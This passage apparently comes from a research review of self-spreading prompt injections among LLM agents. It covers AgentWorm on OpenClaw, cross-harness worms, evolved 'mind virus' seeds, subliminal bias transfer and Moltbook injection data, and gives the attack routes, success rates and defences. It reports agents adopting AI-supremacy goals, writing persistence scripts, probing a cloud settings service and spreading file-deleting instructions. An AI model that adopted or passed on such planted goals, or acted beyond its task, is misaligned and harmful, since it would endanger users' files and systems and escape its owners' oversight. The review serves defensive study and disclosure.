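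The dangerous task was passed on in different words, so a filter that looks for repeated passages, such as the Virtual Donkey, would probably miss this kind of spread. This is only loosely a self-replicating prompt, however. The instruction was passed on because the technician had to do the mixing, and it didn't have to spread any further.

The team tested five OpenAI models released by August 2024, one model at a time, with 36 runs for each combination of model and defence. Without a defence, 23.3 percent of runs ended in a simulated explosion. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 50 percent. The rate was 13.9 percent for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and 19.4 percent for each of the two GPT-4o versions. These rates count only runs in which the attack reached its end, so the attack could infect several agents in a run that still counted as safe.

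The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One added safety instructions telling agents to beware of suspicious messages. The other, which they call a vaccine, gave the agent a false memory of receiving a different malicious request and handling it safely. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also warns other agents. To test whether the defences made agents less willing to follow harmless instructions, the team gave them six odd but harmless requests and counted how often they complied.

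| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made agents suspicious of almost everything unusual. With active instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion, but it accepted only 16.7 percent of the harmless requests, down from 91.7 percent. This drop is the "tax" in the title. The vaccines avoided it on average, so it came from these particular instructions and may not apply to every defence. Active instructions also seemed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, as it prevented explosions in 86.1 percent of runs without a defence but only 66.7 percent with the instructions.

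Peigné and colleagues used agents' acceptance of strange requests as a rough measure of teamwork, and they acknowledge that they did not measure how well the laboratory did its research. They also tested only 12 malicious messages, all meant to cause an explosion. The vaccines might work less well against an attacker who knows about them.

### How a reloaded file makes an infection last

In all these experiments, the infection depended on something temporary, either a picture in an album, a place among three recalled memories, or a task in progress. An injection saved in an instruction file persists because the file is loaded into every session without a search. It sits where the owner's instructions normally go, and nothing marks it as someone else's. Since many agents can edit these files, a message only has to get the agent to save it there.

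Storing the prompt in a file helps it spread mainly by making each infection last longer. If an infected agent infects an average of 0.2 others per session and the infection ends with the session, the reproduction number is 0.2 and the outbreak soon stops. If the infection lasts 20 sessions, the number is 4, as long as there are still uninfected agents to reach. In Gu and colleagues' equation, the file brings γ close to zero.

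Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, express the danger as a sequence of three events:

write → read → act

An agent writes outside text to a file, the harness later feeds the file to a model, and the model takes a risky action because of it. The agent has permission to take each step, and days may pass between them. A check on incoming messages can therefore miss the attack, because no suspicious message has just arrived when the agent acts. Zha and Wang argue that for agents, reading a file is more dangerous than writing to it, because reading changes what the agent decides to do next. Security engineers usually worry most about who can write to a file.

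In tests, an agent that couldn't send messages stayed infected but did not spread the prompt, while one that couldn't write files could still pass it on but did not stay infected. Preventing both infection from persisting and the prompt from spreading required removing both permissions, and an agent without either would not be much use.

### AgentWorm on OpenClaw

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested this kind of attack on an unmodified version of OpenClaw with its default settings. They first released the paper in March 2026, when they called the worm ClawWorm. An infected OpenClaw agent can often message other people's agents in group chats and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but the researchers ran their own agents on a private network with a simulated chat channel.

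An infected agent's instruction file has two additions. One makes the agent carry out the payload at the start of each session, and the other makes it pass the instructions on when it talks in a shared channel. To reach the next agent, the infected agent can share a link to a web page, recommend an add-on package (which OpenClaw calls a skill), or send the instructions directly in a message. Of the three payloads, one collected details about the computer, one used up computing power, and one fetched further orders from a web address.

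Zhang and colleagues ran 50 trials for each combination of route, payload and model, or 2,250 in all. A trial counted as a success only if the new agent stored the instructions, carried out the payload after a restart and passed the worm on. The infected agent had up to three attempts per trial, each with up to eight turns of conversation. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | Web page | Add-on package | Direct message | All routes |
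|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 rejected most web pages and direct messages but accepted 90 percent of the packages, presumably because installing a package normally involves following its set-up instructions. Repeated attempts also succeeded more often. DeepSeek-V3.2 complied on the first attempt in 54 percent of trials and within three attempts in 78 percent, so even a model that usually refuses can be a poor barrier if the sender can keep trying.

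Kimi-K2.5 was the most resistant model, partly because it sometimes stored the payload but then refused to run it. It stored the worm in 65 percent of trials, ran the payload in 48 percent and passed the worm on in 55 percent. Some infected agents therefore spread the worm without running its payload, and an owner who looked only for harmful commands would miss them.

In each of 90 trials, Zhang and colleagues also restarted an infected agent five times. The worm was still in the file after every restart, although the agents did not always carry out its payload.

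The researchers tested how far the worm could spread by running 90 chains of up to five hops with MiniMax-M2.5, the model that had been easiest to infect. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through packages, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Many of the package and web page chains reached the five-hop limit. With a web page or package, the agent passes on only a pointer to a fixed file, so the contents arrive intact. When agents use direct messages, a model has to write the instructions out again, and over several hops an order from a coordinator weakened into a suggestion from a colleague. However, removing one page or package would break every later link in a chain that relies on it.

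The paper also projects how the worm might spread among 40,000 agents. It assumes that each infected agent exposes five others per cycle. Multiplying five by the measured success rates gives a reproduction number of 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5 (5 × 0.84) and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 (5 × 0.40). Even if owners cleaned half of all infected agents every cycle, between 37 and 58 percent would remain infected in the long run. This projection depends on the assumed number of contacts. With one contact per cycle and the same rate of cleaning, the projected outbreak dies out.

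### Spread between different kinds of agent software

Zhang and colleagues also tested a worm written for OpenClaw on Hermes Agent, a separate harness made by Nous Research, to see whether it would work elsewhere. Hermes scans packages before it installs them and loads their full contents only when needed. The scanner blocked the original worm every time. After the researchers adapted the worm, it succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials, compared with 91 percent for packages on OpenClaw with the same model.

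Zha and Wang went further and had one worm cross between harnesses. They wrote a program that searches a harness's source code for files that an agent can change and that later reach its model. It found 31 such files in three open-source harnesses, which the paper calls Frameworks A, B and C. Twenty-six of them enter the context as though the user had typed them. The models obeyed instructions in these files more readily than instructions in the system prompt, which holds the standing rules. The paper rates compliance as "high" for the first group and "lower" for the second, but gives no numbers.

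The worm's best target was a list of scheduled tasks. Some harnesses wake the agent at regular intervals to check such a list, so an infected agent can send the worm on without receiving a message. In each harness, the researchers started the infection with a single message, and no human did anything after that. The worm infected three agents in a row in each of the three harnesses, and three in a chain that crossed between harnesses. Zha and Wang call these three-hop chains, counting each infected agent as a hop. If the researchers' message infected the first agent, the worm passed from agent to agent only twice in each chain.

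The paper reports success rates of 100 percent for both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, over one hop and over several, but it doesn't give the number of trials, so these rates could rest on only a few. The tests are good evidence that a worm can cross between harnesses, but weak evidence of how often it would. The researchers also used language models to look for wording that survives summarising and paraphrasing. They report, without giving figures, that this wording kept its effect better than ordinary wording. If so, the loss of fidelity that slowed AgentWorm's direct messages may be a weaker protection than it looks.

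### Defences and disclosure

The easiest defence is to write safety rules in the agent's instruction file. Zhang and colleagues tested four of the five models with rules that OpenClaw users had published. General advice to be careful reduced the worm's success rate from 65 to 55 percent. A rule to treat outside content as information and never as instructions reduced it to 53 percent, and an explicit ban on changing the agent's own files to 37 percent. The rules are weak because they sit in the same file as the worm. When the two conflicted, the models tended to follow whichever gave more concrete steps.

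Restricting which commands the agent may run stopped all the payloads. The success rate, as the paper defines it, fell to zero, but agents still stored the worm in 75 percent of trials and passed it on in 70 percent. A worm whose payload needs none of the blocked commands would be unaffected.

OpenClaw's sandbox did better, and no trial with it on produced a lasting infection. It runs the agent's tools in an isolated container and discards any changes to the instruction file when the session ends. Presumably it also discards changes that the agent's owner wanted, but the researchers did not measure that loss. Their conclusion that the sandbox completely breaks the infection loop may be too strong, because Zha and Wang's agents could still pass a prompt on when they couldn't write files. Even so, preventing lasting infections may be enough to bring the reproduction number below one.

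Few owners seem to use the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, and none had it switched on. However, most were templates or backups, and only 14 of the files they collected came from active deployments, so the survey is weak evidence about the 40,000 or so agents in use.

Zha and Wang propose a more thorough defence called RTW-A, which tracks where text came from. The harness labels a file as tainted if outside text may have influenced it, and won't show that file to a model that is free to take risky actions. It locks the core instruction files and allows only short structured entries into long-term memory. When an agent has read outside text, it needs approval to send messages, run commands or change important files. None of these rules depend on the model's decisions, so a prompt can't bypass them by manipulating the model.

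The paper includes a proof that no worm can complete the write, read and act sequence under RTW-A. The proof assumes that the harness catches every risky read and action and never loses a label, and meeting those assumptions is most of the difficulty of building such a system. In tests on Framework A, the defence blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated. They say it did not disrupt normal work, but do not report how many legitimate actions it blocked. An email assistant reads outside text before nearly everything it does, so it might need approval for nearly every reply.

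Both research teams told the developers before publishing. Zhang and colleagues reported the weaknesses through OpenClaw's security page on GitHub and left key parts of the payloads out of their paper. Zha and Wang notified all three development teams and withheld the names of the harnesses, the vulnerable files and the attack text while fixes were under way.

### What the experiments have in common

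| Experiment | How the first infection began | Models | Furthest spread measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Researchers put a picture in one or more albums | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP | Nearly all of a million agents |
| Lee and Tiwari, chains | A document contained the prompt | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo | The end of the chain |
| Lee and Tiwari, town | Researchers overwrote one agent's instructions | GPT-4o | All 50 agents |
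| Peigné and colleagues | Researchers messaged one agent | Five OpenAI models, one per run | Three hops in a published example |
| Zhang and colleagues | Researchers edited one agent's instruction file | MiniMax-M2.5 in the chain tests | Five hops, the most allowed |
| Zha and Wang | Researchers sent one message | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Three agents in a row |

Researchers planted all of these infections. In three of the six set-ups, they changed the first agent's memory or instructions directly, which skipped the step an outside attacker would find hardest. The experiments measure how an infection spreads once it exists, but not how often one would start.

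The agents also had broad permissions, and nobody was watching them. The permissions were fairly realistic for AgentWorm, since they were OpenClaw's defaults. But the test channel carried little besides the attack. A real group chat is full of other messages, and a person in it might ask why one agent is telling another to rewrite its instructions. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and lower success rates outside the laboratory.

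Most of the populations were uniform as well. If every agent runs the same model and harness, a prompt that works on one is likely to work on the next. In a mixed population, many contacts don't cause an infection. AgentWorm's projected reproduction number for Kimi-K2.5 is 2.0, but if only two in five of the agents it reached were vulnerable, the number would be 0.8 and the outbreak would fade. The two tests that mixed models or harnesses, by Gu and colleagues and by Zha and Wang, found that a worm could spread between them, but neither measured spread through a population as varied as the one on the internet.

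Most of these features make spread look easier than it would be in practice. AgentWorm's fixed templates make it look harder, because a real attacker could keep rewriting a prompt until it worked. AgentWorm's success rates are therefore not an upper limit for the models tested.

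## Can a goal spread because agents adopt it?

Morris II spread because models repeated its text on command, and AgentWorm spread because agents saved its instructions to their own files. An idea might also spread because one agent persuades another to adopt it. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that send each other ordinary, readable messages. The paper defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes the agents that adopt it pass it on. In its tests, an agent has adopted an idea if it writes the idea into its files as its own or acts on it, whether or not it believes the idea.

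The tests used a small team of coding agents and a long chain of agents that interacted in pairs. Some of the mind viruses carried an ideology, and others contained instructions to do something specific, such as delete files.

### How the researchers bred the seeds

Each outbreak began with a seed, a passage that gave the first agent an idea and a drive to spread it. Because it is hard to guess which wording will spread, the researchers used an evolutionary search. They tested a batch of seeds on small groups of agents and scored how well each one spread. A language model then wrote variations on the best seeds, using the scores and in some cases the agents' conversations, and the researchers tested the new batch in the same way. A penalty for near-duplicates kept the search from settling too early on one wording. A search typically ran for about nine generations in the coding team and up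 to 14 in the chain.

Claude models mostly refused to write mind viruses, so Kimi K2.5, an open model, wrote nearly all the variations. For the coding team, the researchers bred the harmless seeds on both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, but bred the harmful ones only on Gemini because every attempt on Haiku had failed. This affects comparisons between models, because a model that resists a seed bred on Gemini may be hard to persuade in general, or may only resist the arguments that work on Gemini.

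### A coding team with one convert

Six agents shared a software project and a list of tasks, and each had 30 turns. Five started without the seed idea and could write files, run commands and message each other. The sixth had the idea in its system prompt and could only send messages. In one layout it could message all the others, and in the second it could message only one agent, which could then reach the rest.

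The team tested four ideologies. Two were fairly harmless: concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems. The other two were the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans. The results for national supremacy are averaged over separate seeds for China, the United States and Germany.

Near the end, the harness sent each clean agent a warning that its context was about to disappear and gave it a last chance to write in its private memory file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as an infection. In the whale test, an agent that merely retold a whale story scored 1. To score 3, an agent had to take up the cause independently, for example by proposing ways to protect whales or building a tool for whale research.

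Harmful ideologies spread less readily than harmless ones. AI supremacy infected agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but none running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. AI welfare spread on every model except DeepSeek, whose agents did not record it in their memory files. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute this mainly to DeepSeek's limited ability rather than to resistance.

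Adoption fell sharply when the idea had to pass through an intermediate agent. That agent sometimes converted others, but the spread usually stopped there. In the fully connected layout, much of the spread came directly from the original agent, which repeatedly messaged everyone. This resembles a broadcast more than an epidemic, because five agents can accept an idea from one source and still have a reproduction number below one, meaning that each converts fewer than one other agent on average.

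Some teams abandoned their work. After one Claude Haiku 4.5 team took up the whale cause, its agents wrote code for translating whale sounds and planned to contact marine biologists, but couldn't because they had no email. In a Gemini 3 Flash team with the AI supremacy seed, agents wrote manifestos, put the message in shared files and set up scripts to keep it there. One agent also sent a command to the cloud provider's internal settings service.

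That command was the most serious escalation and occurred in only one of 20 trials. Scripts for spreading the message or keeping it in place were much more common, as was talk of isolating or "purging" unconverted agents. Sometimes the agents talking this way had themselves started clean. None of this did any real damage, but the agents had only 30 turns in a sandbox with little to harm. The low rate of escalation may not carry over to agents with more time and wider permissions.

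### A chain of agents that meet once

The second setting, the virus chain, tests whether an idea can keep spreading without its original source. Each agent has its own computer, with an empty memory file and an instruction file that contains OpenClaw's standard text by default. Two agents meet and have ten turns each to talk and act. The harness then wipes the conversation, so the idea survives only if the new agent has saved it in a file. Infected agents then meet new ones, and the researchers discard the rest.

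If every infected agent met several others, a successful idea would soon need more simulations than anyone could run. The researchers therefore fixed the number of meetings at each hop and measured the share that led to an infection. For an idea to reach more agents at each hop, each host has to meet more than two uninfected agents if the infection rate is 50 percent, or more than ten if it is 10 percent.

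The seeds from the coding team did poorly in the chain. The seeds for AI supremacy and German supremacy failed at the first meeting, and the whale seeds lasted only a few hops. The other three ideologies reached the tenth hop, but by then the agents showed little sign of holding them. So the researchers bred new seeds in two-hop chains and rewarded those that both spread and kept their ideology.

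### How the message fades while the spread continues

The researchers tested whether an infected agent had adopted the ideology by asking it questions designed to draw it out. One asked for help arguing against a friend who thought China was superior. Another asked for tips on shutting down outdated AI agents, to see whether the answer would defend the agents' welfare. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 2. In the ten-hop tests, an agent could stay in the chain whatever its score, as long as its files contained something it was likely to pass on, so the researchers could track spread separately from adoption of the ideology.

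With some seeds, the ideology faded with each hop while the infection rate held steady. An AI welfare message began as a call to write down one's stance on AI rights. By a late hop, it no longer mentioned rights, and agents were urging each other to treat the next mind as real and to record the choice. A message about American dominance became a document about the agents' dependence on ordinary computer hardware and the Linux operating system, with no mention of America.

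The fading had two causes. Agents were often reluctant to overwrite their standard instruction file, so they merged the new message with the file's advice to be helpful, which softened the message. They also retold it in their own words, and each retelling tended to drop whatever the agent found hardest to accept. The chain ends with any agent that drops the request to pass the message on, but it can continue even if everything else in the message changes. A high infection rate is therefore poor evidence that an attacker's goal has spread.

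The evolutionary search got around this by producing seeds with instructions to copy some or all of the text exactly. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare these seeds to a quine, a computer program whose output is its own source code. An agent that paraphrases has to decide what matters, so its preferences affect the text each time, but exact copying requires no such decision. If each copy keeps 99 percent of the text, about 90 percent remains after ten hops, compared with about a third if each copy keeps 90 percent.

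Gemini 3 Flash often replaced its whole instruction file with the seed. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so less readily, so the seeds that worked on it had agents save the text in additional files. Even with this method, many seeds that did well over two hops lost their ideology in longer chains, and no harmful ideology spread at all on Haiku.

A repetition filter such as the Virtual Donkey should find an attacker's seed much more easily if agents copy it exactly than if they paraphrase it. But a paraphrased seed is more likely to lose its content as it spreads.

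### Spreading an instruction to act

The team also bred seeds for four specific actions:

- creating a text file that advertises a cryptocurrency
- secretly altering the tool that saves code, so that it labels the user's files
- deleting files from the user's home directory
- running an installation script from an unknown source

All four seeds spread through Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. After a small drop at the second hop, infection rates stayed roughly constant because most agents copied the text exactly. In longer runs of 20 hops, some altered versions spread better than the originals. A fifth seed, meant to leak secrets, had some success on Gemini but never spread on Haiku.

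Where an agent stored the text made a large difference. This table shows what happened when infected agents met new ones. Some rows don't add up to 100 percent because of rounding.

| Where the infected agent kept the text | New agent infected | Infected agent failed to pass it on | New agent refused or did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: researchers put it in the instruction file | 61% | 1% | 38% |
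| Later agents: instruction file (88% of cases) | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agents: other files (12% of cases) | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that kept the text in other files mostly failed to spread it because they never brought it up. In the next session it was not in their system prompt, and they overlooked or dismissed it. If we count only the meetings in which the infected agent did pass the text on, the success rates are 71 percent for instruction files and 55 percent for other files, a much smaller gap than across all meetings, so the instruction file works mainly as a reminder. A host that keeps the text there would need about two meetings on average to infect one new agent, compared with about six for a host that keeps it elsewhere. An owner who stops the agent from editing its instruction file would slow the spread considerably, even if the agent could still write to other files.

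### Which models refused, and what helped them

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action seeds. Even when the researchers put a seed in its own instruction file, it refused to pass the seed on, removed it and warned the other agent. It described the text as a self-propagating worm that secretly changed how the user's tools behaved. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. In one exchange, it wrote that spreading self-copying instructions was unsafe even if the action they carried was harmless. It complied more often when the researchers replaced its instruction file with a line saying its identity was not yet defined.

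GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so capability alone doesn't predict resistance. Both models had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, so they seem to have recognised a harmful ideology more reliably than a harmful task. The successful action seeds presented the action as useful, and once an agent accepted that, it was also more willing to pass the instructions on. Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to the self-copying itself, so they did not need to work out whether the payload was dangerous.

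Agents with an undefined identity and nothing to do were the easiest to infect. Those with coding tasks spread the text less, mainly because they were distracted. An infected agent would find its unfinished project files and return to work without passing the text on. A detailed personality did not protect against the action seeds. An agent playing a pirate installed the software and saved the instructions in pirate dialect. Agents were more suspicious when the harness identified their setting as a social network for agents.

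A short warning worked best. It told agents that some other agents carried ideas designed to spread, and that any request to do something and pass it on was a sign of such an idea. Adding this paragraph to the end of the instruction file reduced infections in the chain to almost zero. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean up its own file.

The researchers then tried to breed seeds that could get past the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 seeds on Claude Haiku 4.5, none had spread beyond one hop, and the best spread that far only about 5 percent of the time. The seeds needed a clear request to pass them on, and agents had been warned to look for such requests. When the search produced subtler requests, agents stopped passing the text on.

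Written rules did much less against AgentWorm, which still succeeded 37 percent of the time under the strictest of them. The models were different, and AgentWorm's instructions often arrived in an add-on package or a web page instead of as an argument from a stranger. The wording may also have mattered, because the *Mind Viruses* warning describes how the attack spreads, whereas the rules tested against AgentWorm covered caution, outside content and file changes. Nobody has tested the two defences on the same worm, so near-total protection has so far been shown only for the kind of seed and the models used in *Mind Viruses*. Papadopoulos and colleagues accept that a seed built around a jailbreak might get past the warning.

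### Failure on a simulated social network

In the virus chain, an infected agent has its listener's full attention during a meeting. To test a less favourable setting, the researchers built Clawstagram, a private imitation of Moltbook, and let six agents fill it with posts. Each test agent then browsed the site with the seed as the latest post. If the agent became infected, the harness wiped its context, and the agent returned to the site, which now had newer posts. To continue the chain, it had to write a post that would infect another agent.

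No seed infected an agent at the second hop, even when the payload was harmless and the agents had blank instruction files. Some seeds infected the first reader, but that agent had also read many philosophical posts, and its own post mixed the seed with their themes until little of the seed was left. One agent turned a simple welcome ritual into a meditation on consciousness and left out the instructions that the next reader needed.

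The team's only success relied on ordinary software, an installation script that they changed to overwrite the agent's instruction file directly. An agent only had to run the script. This hybrid spread from one agent to another about 60 percent of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5 percent of the time on GPT-5.4, and it did not work on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers did not test a longer chain.

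Clawstagram may have made spread look harder than it is on a real site. Returning agents often recognised the same few names and may have seen little point in repeating themselves. But the site was small and the seed was always near the top, which would have helped it spread. The researchers also found no clear case of a mind virus spreading from agent to agent in a collection of real Moltbook posts.

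### Why so many seeds sound alike

Many of the seeds used the same vocabulary, whatever they were promoting. They referred to resonance, echoes and signals, called agents "nodes", presented instructions as protocols and appealed to the survival of memory. Some used impressive but empty technical language. Papadopoulos and colleagues called this style a "viral persona" and asked whether it helps an idea spread or is just how language models write about spreading.

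Much of the seeds' thematic content comes from the model that writes them. The researchers had Kimi K2.5 write new seeds without any selection and compared them with the successful evolved ones. Protocols came up in 85 percent of the unselected seeds and 93 percent of the evolved ones, and consciousness or persistence in 96 and 99 percent. Two themes were less common in the evolved seeds: resonance dropped from 29 to 22 percent, and a coming unity from 50 to 14 percent. If these themes strongly helped seeds spread, selection should have made them much more common. Most of the other models tested as writers used similar themes, but Llama 3.3 mostly did not.

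The themes seem to help some harmful ideologies spread. When a language model rewrote the coding-team seeds without the themes, the seeds spread less well, especially the harmful ones. Rewriting a seed around two of the themes usually reduced its spread less, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the whole drop. In the chain, however, one seed for American dominance spread better without the themes, and removing them from the action seeds had no consistent effect. The researchers suggest that grand language may make a harmful idea easier for a model to accept.

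They also compared the internal activity of two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B, on themed and plain versions of the same seeds, and extracted the difference as a direction. When they strengthened the activity in that direction, agents with a harmless passion, such as a love of books, became more likely to message another agent about it. But the themed seeds may also have urged agents more strongly to spread the idea, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. A detector that relied on words such as "resonance" would partly detect word choices typical of whichever model wrote the seed.

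### A "real but currently limited" threat

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a "real but currently limited threat". A seed takes considerable effort to breed and may fail on another model or in another setting. Training against jailbreaks also helps against harmful seeds, and a short warning is easy to add. Attackers often have easier options. The coding agents all shared one machine, so an attacker who controlled any of them would already have access to it. On a social network where any post can reach any agent, an attacker may find it simpler to flood the site with automated posts.

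The attack would become more useful if companies ran many specialised agents and exposed only a few to outsiders. A spreading idea might then be the only way to reach an agent that has valuable permissions but is several hops from the exposed ones. The idea could also be hard to remove, since any agent missed in the cleanup could reinfect the others.

Several features of the experiments made it easier than usual for goals to spread. The agents in the chain had little to do, could edit part of their own system prompt, and had ten uninterrupted turns with a stranger. However, the basic method used to search for seeds made spread harder. It failed to find a file-deleting seed that worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, but Claude Code, a coding agent that could read the transcripts and revise the seed itself, then found one. The experiments ended too soon to show whether infected agents would pursue their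 new goals for days or weeks.

Most of the tests used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, partly because they were easier to infect, so the results are weaker evidence about other models. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two took part in its fellowship programme. The paper names these affiliations but does not discuss them as a limitation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the most resistant models in the study, also judged infections in the coding team. It is somewhat reassuring that the results include Haiku spreading an instruction to delete users' files, and that the team has published its code and transcripts so that others can check the comparison. The researchers also tried and failed to breed seeds specifically for Sonnet, which is stronger evidence of its resistance than a test using only seeds made for other models.

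### A bias that no agent states

In *Mind Viruses*, anyone reading the infected agents' messages could see what they were promoting. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied a bias that passes between agents without appearing in their messages. It used subliminal prompting, in which text about one subject changes a model's answers about an apparently unrelated one. For example, prompting Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to be fond of the number 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

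The researchers tried every three-digit number on a single agent and, for each of ten animals, kept the ten numbers that most inclined the agent towards that animal. They then arranged six agents in a line and instructed the first, Agent 0, to love one of the numbers and to get everyone to mention it. Each agent answered the message it received and wrote one for the next. The other five had ordinary instructions and heard about the number only through those messages. After 20 such conversations per number, the researchers asked every agent about its favourite animal and collected 200 answers each time. They excluded conversations that named the animal, which made up fewer than 1 percent.

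Any enthusiastic conversation about a number can change what a model says about animals, so the researchers repeated the test with ten random numbers. The table shows how many times as often agents named the target animal after a chosen number as after a random one. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Agent | Lion, best of ten numbers | Lion, average of ten numbers | Median of ten animals, average of ten numbers |
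|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (told to love the number) | 65.6 | 20.2 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 24.7 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 23.9 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The bias weakened quickly but did not vanish. Across the first three agents, 29 of the 30 animal-agent combinations showed a statistically significant difference from random numbers. At Agent 5, after five hops, only three of the ten animals did. The results were similar when the conversation travelled back along the chain of agents.

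The averages are a fairer guide than the best-of-ten column, which compares the most successful chosen number with an average random one. The best of any ten numbers will usually beat an average. Weckbecker and colleagues also report that Agent 5 named one animal up to 437 times as often as a model that had not had the conversation. But some animals almost never come up without a conversation, so a small increase produces a huge ratio. Where the ratios were extreme, random numbers also raised the rate drastically.

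A second experiment tested whether a number could make agents less truthful. Three agents talked about a number and then answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The researchers compared ten numbers that had raised a single agent's accuracy with ten that had lowered it. The average gaps were statistically significant but very small, at 1.0 percentage point for Agent 0, 0.6 for Agent 1 and 0.4 for Agent 2. Agent 2 scored about 74 percent with either kind of number, compared with 78.7 percent for the model without any conversation. Talking about a number at all therefore lowered its accuracy roughly ten times as much as the choice of number did. In the version listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, *Thought Virus* has a milder subtitle, with "subliminal biases" instead of "viral misalignment".

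The attack is only partly hidden. The agents openly praise the number to one another because Agent 0 was instructed to make everyone mention it, and the animal bias spreads with the number. A filter that searches for mentions of lions would find nothing, but one that flags several agents suddenly praising 613 might catch the attack. The bias also depends on a link between number and animal that differs between models. In a team with mixed models, the number could reach every agent but shift the animal preferences of only some.

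Weckbecker and colleagues gave Agent 0 its bias through the system prompt, which an outside attacker usually can't edit. They suspect that an injected message would also work, since messages were enough to influence the other five agents, but they did not test this or whether the bias outlasts the conversation. Subliminal effects can last longer when they pass through training. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* reports that a teacher agent can pass an unsafe habit, such as deleting files, to a student model trained on records of its work. Training changes the student's weights, so clearing its files and context would not remove the habit. In *Thought Virus* the weights never change, and the bias spreads to a new agent only if the number reaches that agent's context.

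## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

A self-replicating prompt spreads in four steps: someone posts text meant to steer agents (an attempt), an agent reads it (exposure), the agent saves it or acts on it (adoption), and the agent passes it to another agent that adopts it too (onward transmission). Evidence from real systems may show only some of these steps. The best-documented cases of 2026 come from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and from two incidents in which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on sites they had no permission to use. These cases include many attempts, and many agents acted on what they read. There is much less evidence of onward transmission, and most of it concerns useful methods rather than text that instructed agents to copy it.

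### Injected text on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, works much like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in themed communities. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), the OpenClaw harness wakes an agent at intervals of four hours or more to browse the site and decide whether to post. Agents therefore read strangers' text on a timer, without a person asking them to, which makes it easier for a worm to spread. By the counts on the home page shown in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the site had 2.8 million agents but only 1.5 million posts, so at least 1.3 million of those agents had no post on the site.

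Li repeats a widely quoted figure that 2.6 percent of Moltbook's content contained prompt injections. The figure comes from *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), for which Riegler and Gautam collected 19,802 posts from the site's first four days. They found 506 with embedded instructions for any agent that read them. One account wrote 60 of these, nearly all duplicates, which asked readers to upvote the post and follow another account.

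The sample covered a little under half of the posts on the site at the time, and the figure counts only attempts. The abstract published by Simula, the Norwegian institute where both researchers work, says manipulation between AIs is "both effective and scalable", but the report does not give the number of agents that obeyed. The busiest account's posts also didn't ask readers to copy them, so an agent that obeyed would not have infected others, although its upvote might have put the post in front of more readers.

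A later self-published paper, *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, reports a rate of 10.07 percent. This may reflect a different definition of injection as much as a real increase, and it also measures attempts.

Zenity Labs, part of a security company, measured exposure more directly. Its researchers posted links on Moltbook to a site they controlled and counted the visits. The Decoder reports that more than 1,000 separate agent endpoints from over 70 countries followed the links within a week. This is good evidence that posts by strangers reached many agents and could prompt them to act. But following a link is a small step for an agent that is already browsing, and the researchers deliberately did not test whether agents would accept a harmful instruction or pass one on.

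### How much of the activity came from people

If a person reads a prompt on Moltbook and tells their own agent to repost it, the text has spread, but no agent has infected another. People could influence what appeared on the site in several ways, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as having no human users in the loop. Li recounts that the security firm Wiz found the site's database unprotected and learned from it that about 17,000 human accounts ran the claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that anyone could use the same flaw to post as any agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people bypassed the site's agent verification to run spam and injection campaigns. Owners also write the files containing their agents' instructions on what to believe and when to post, according to the same paper.

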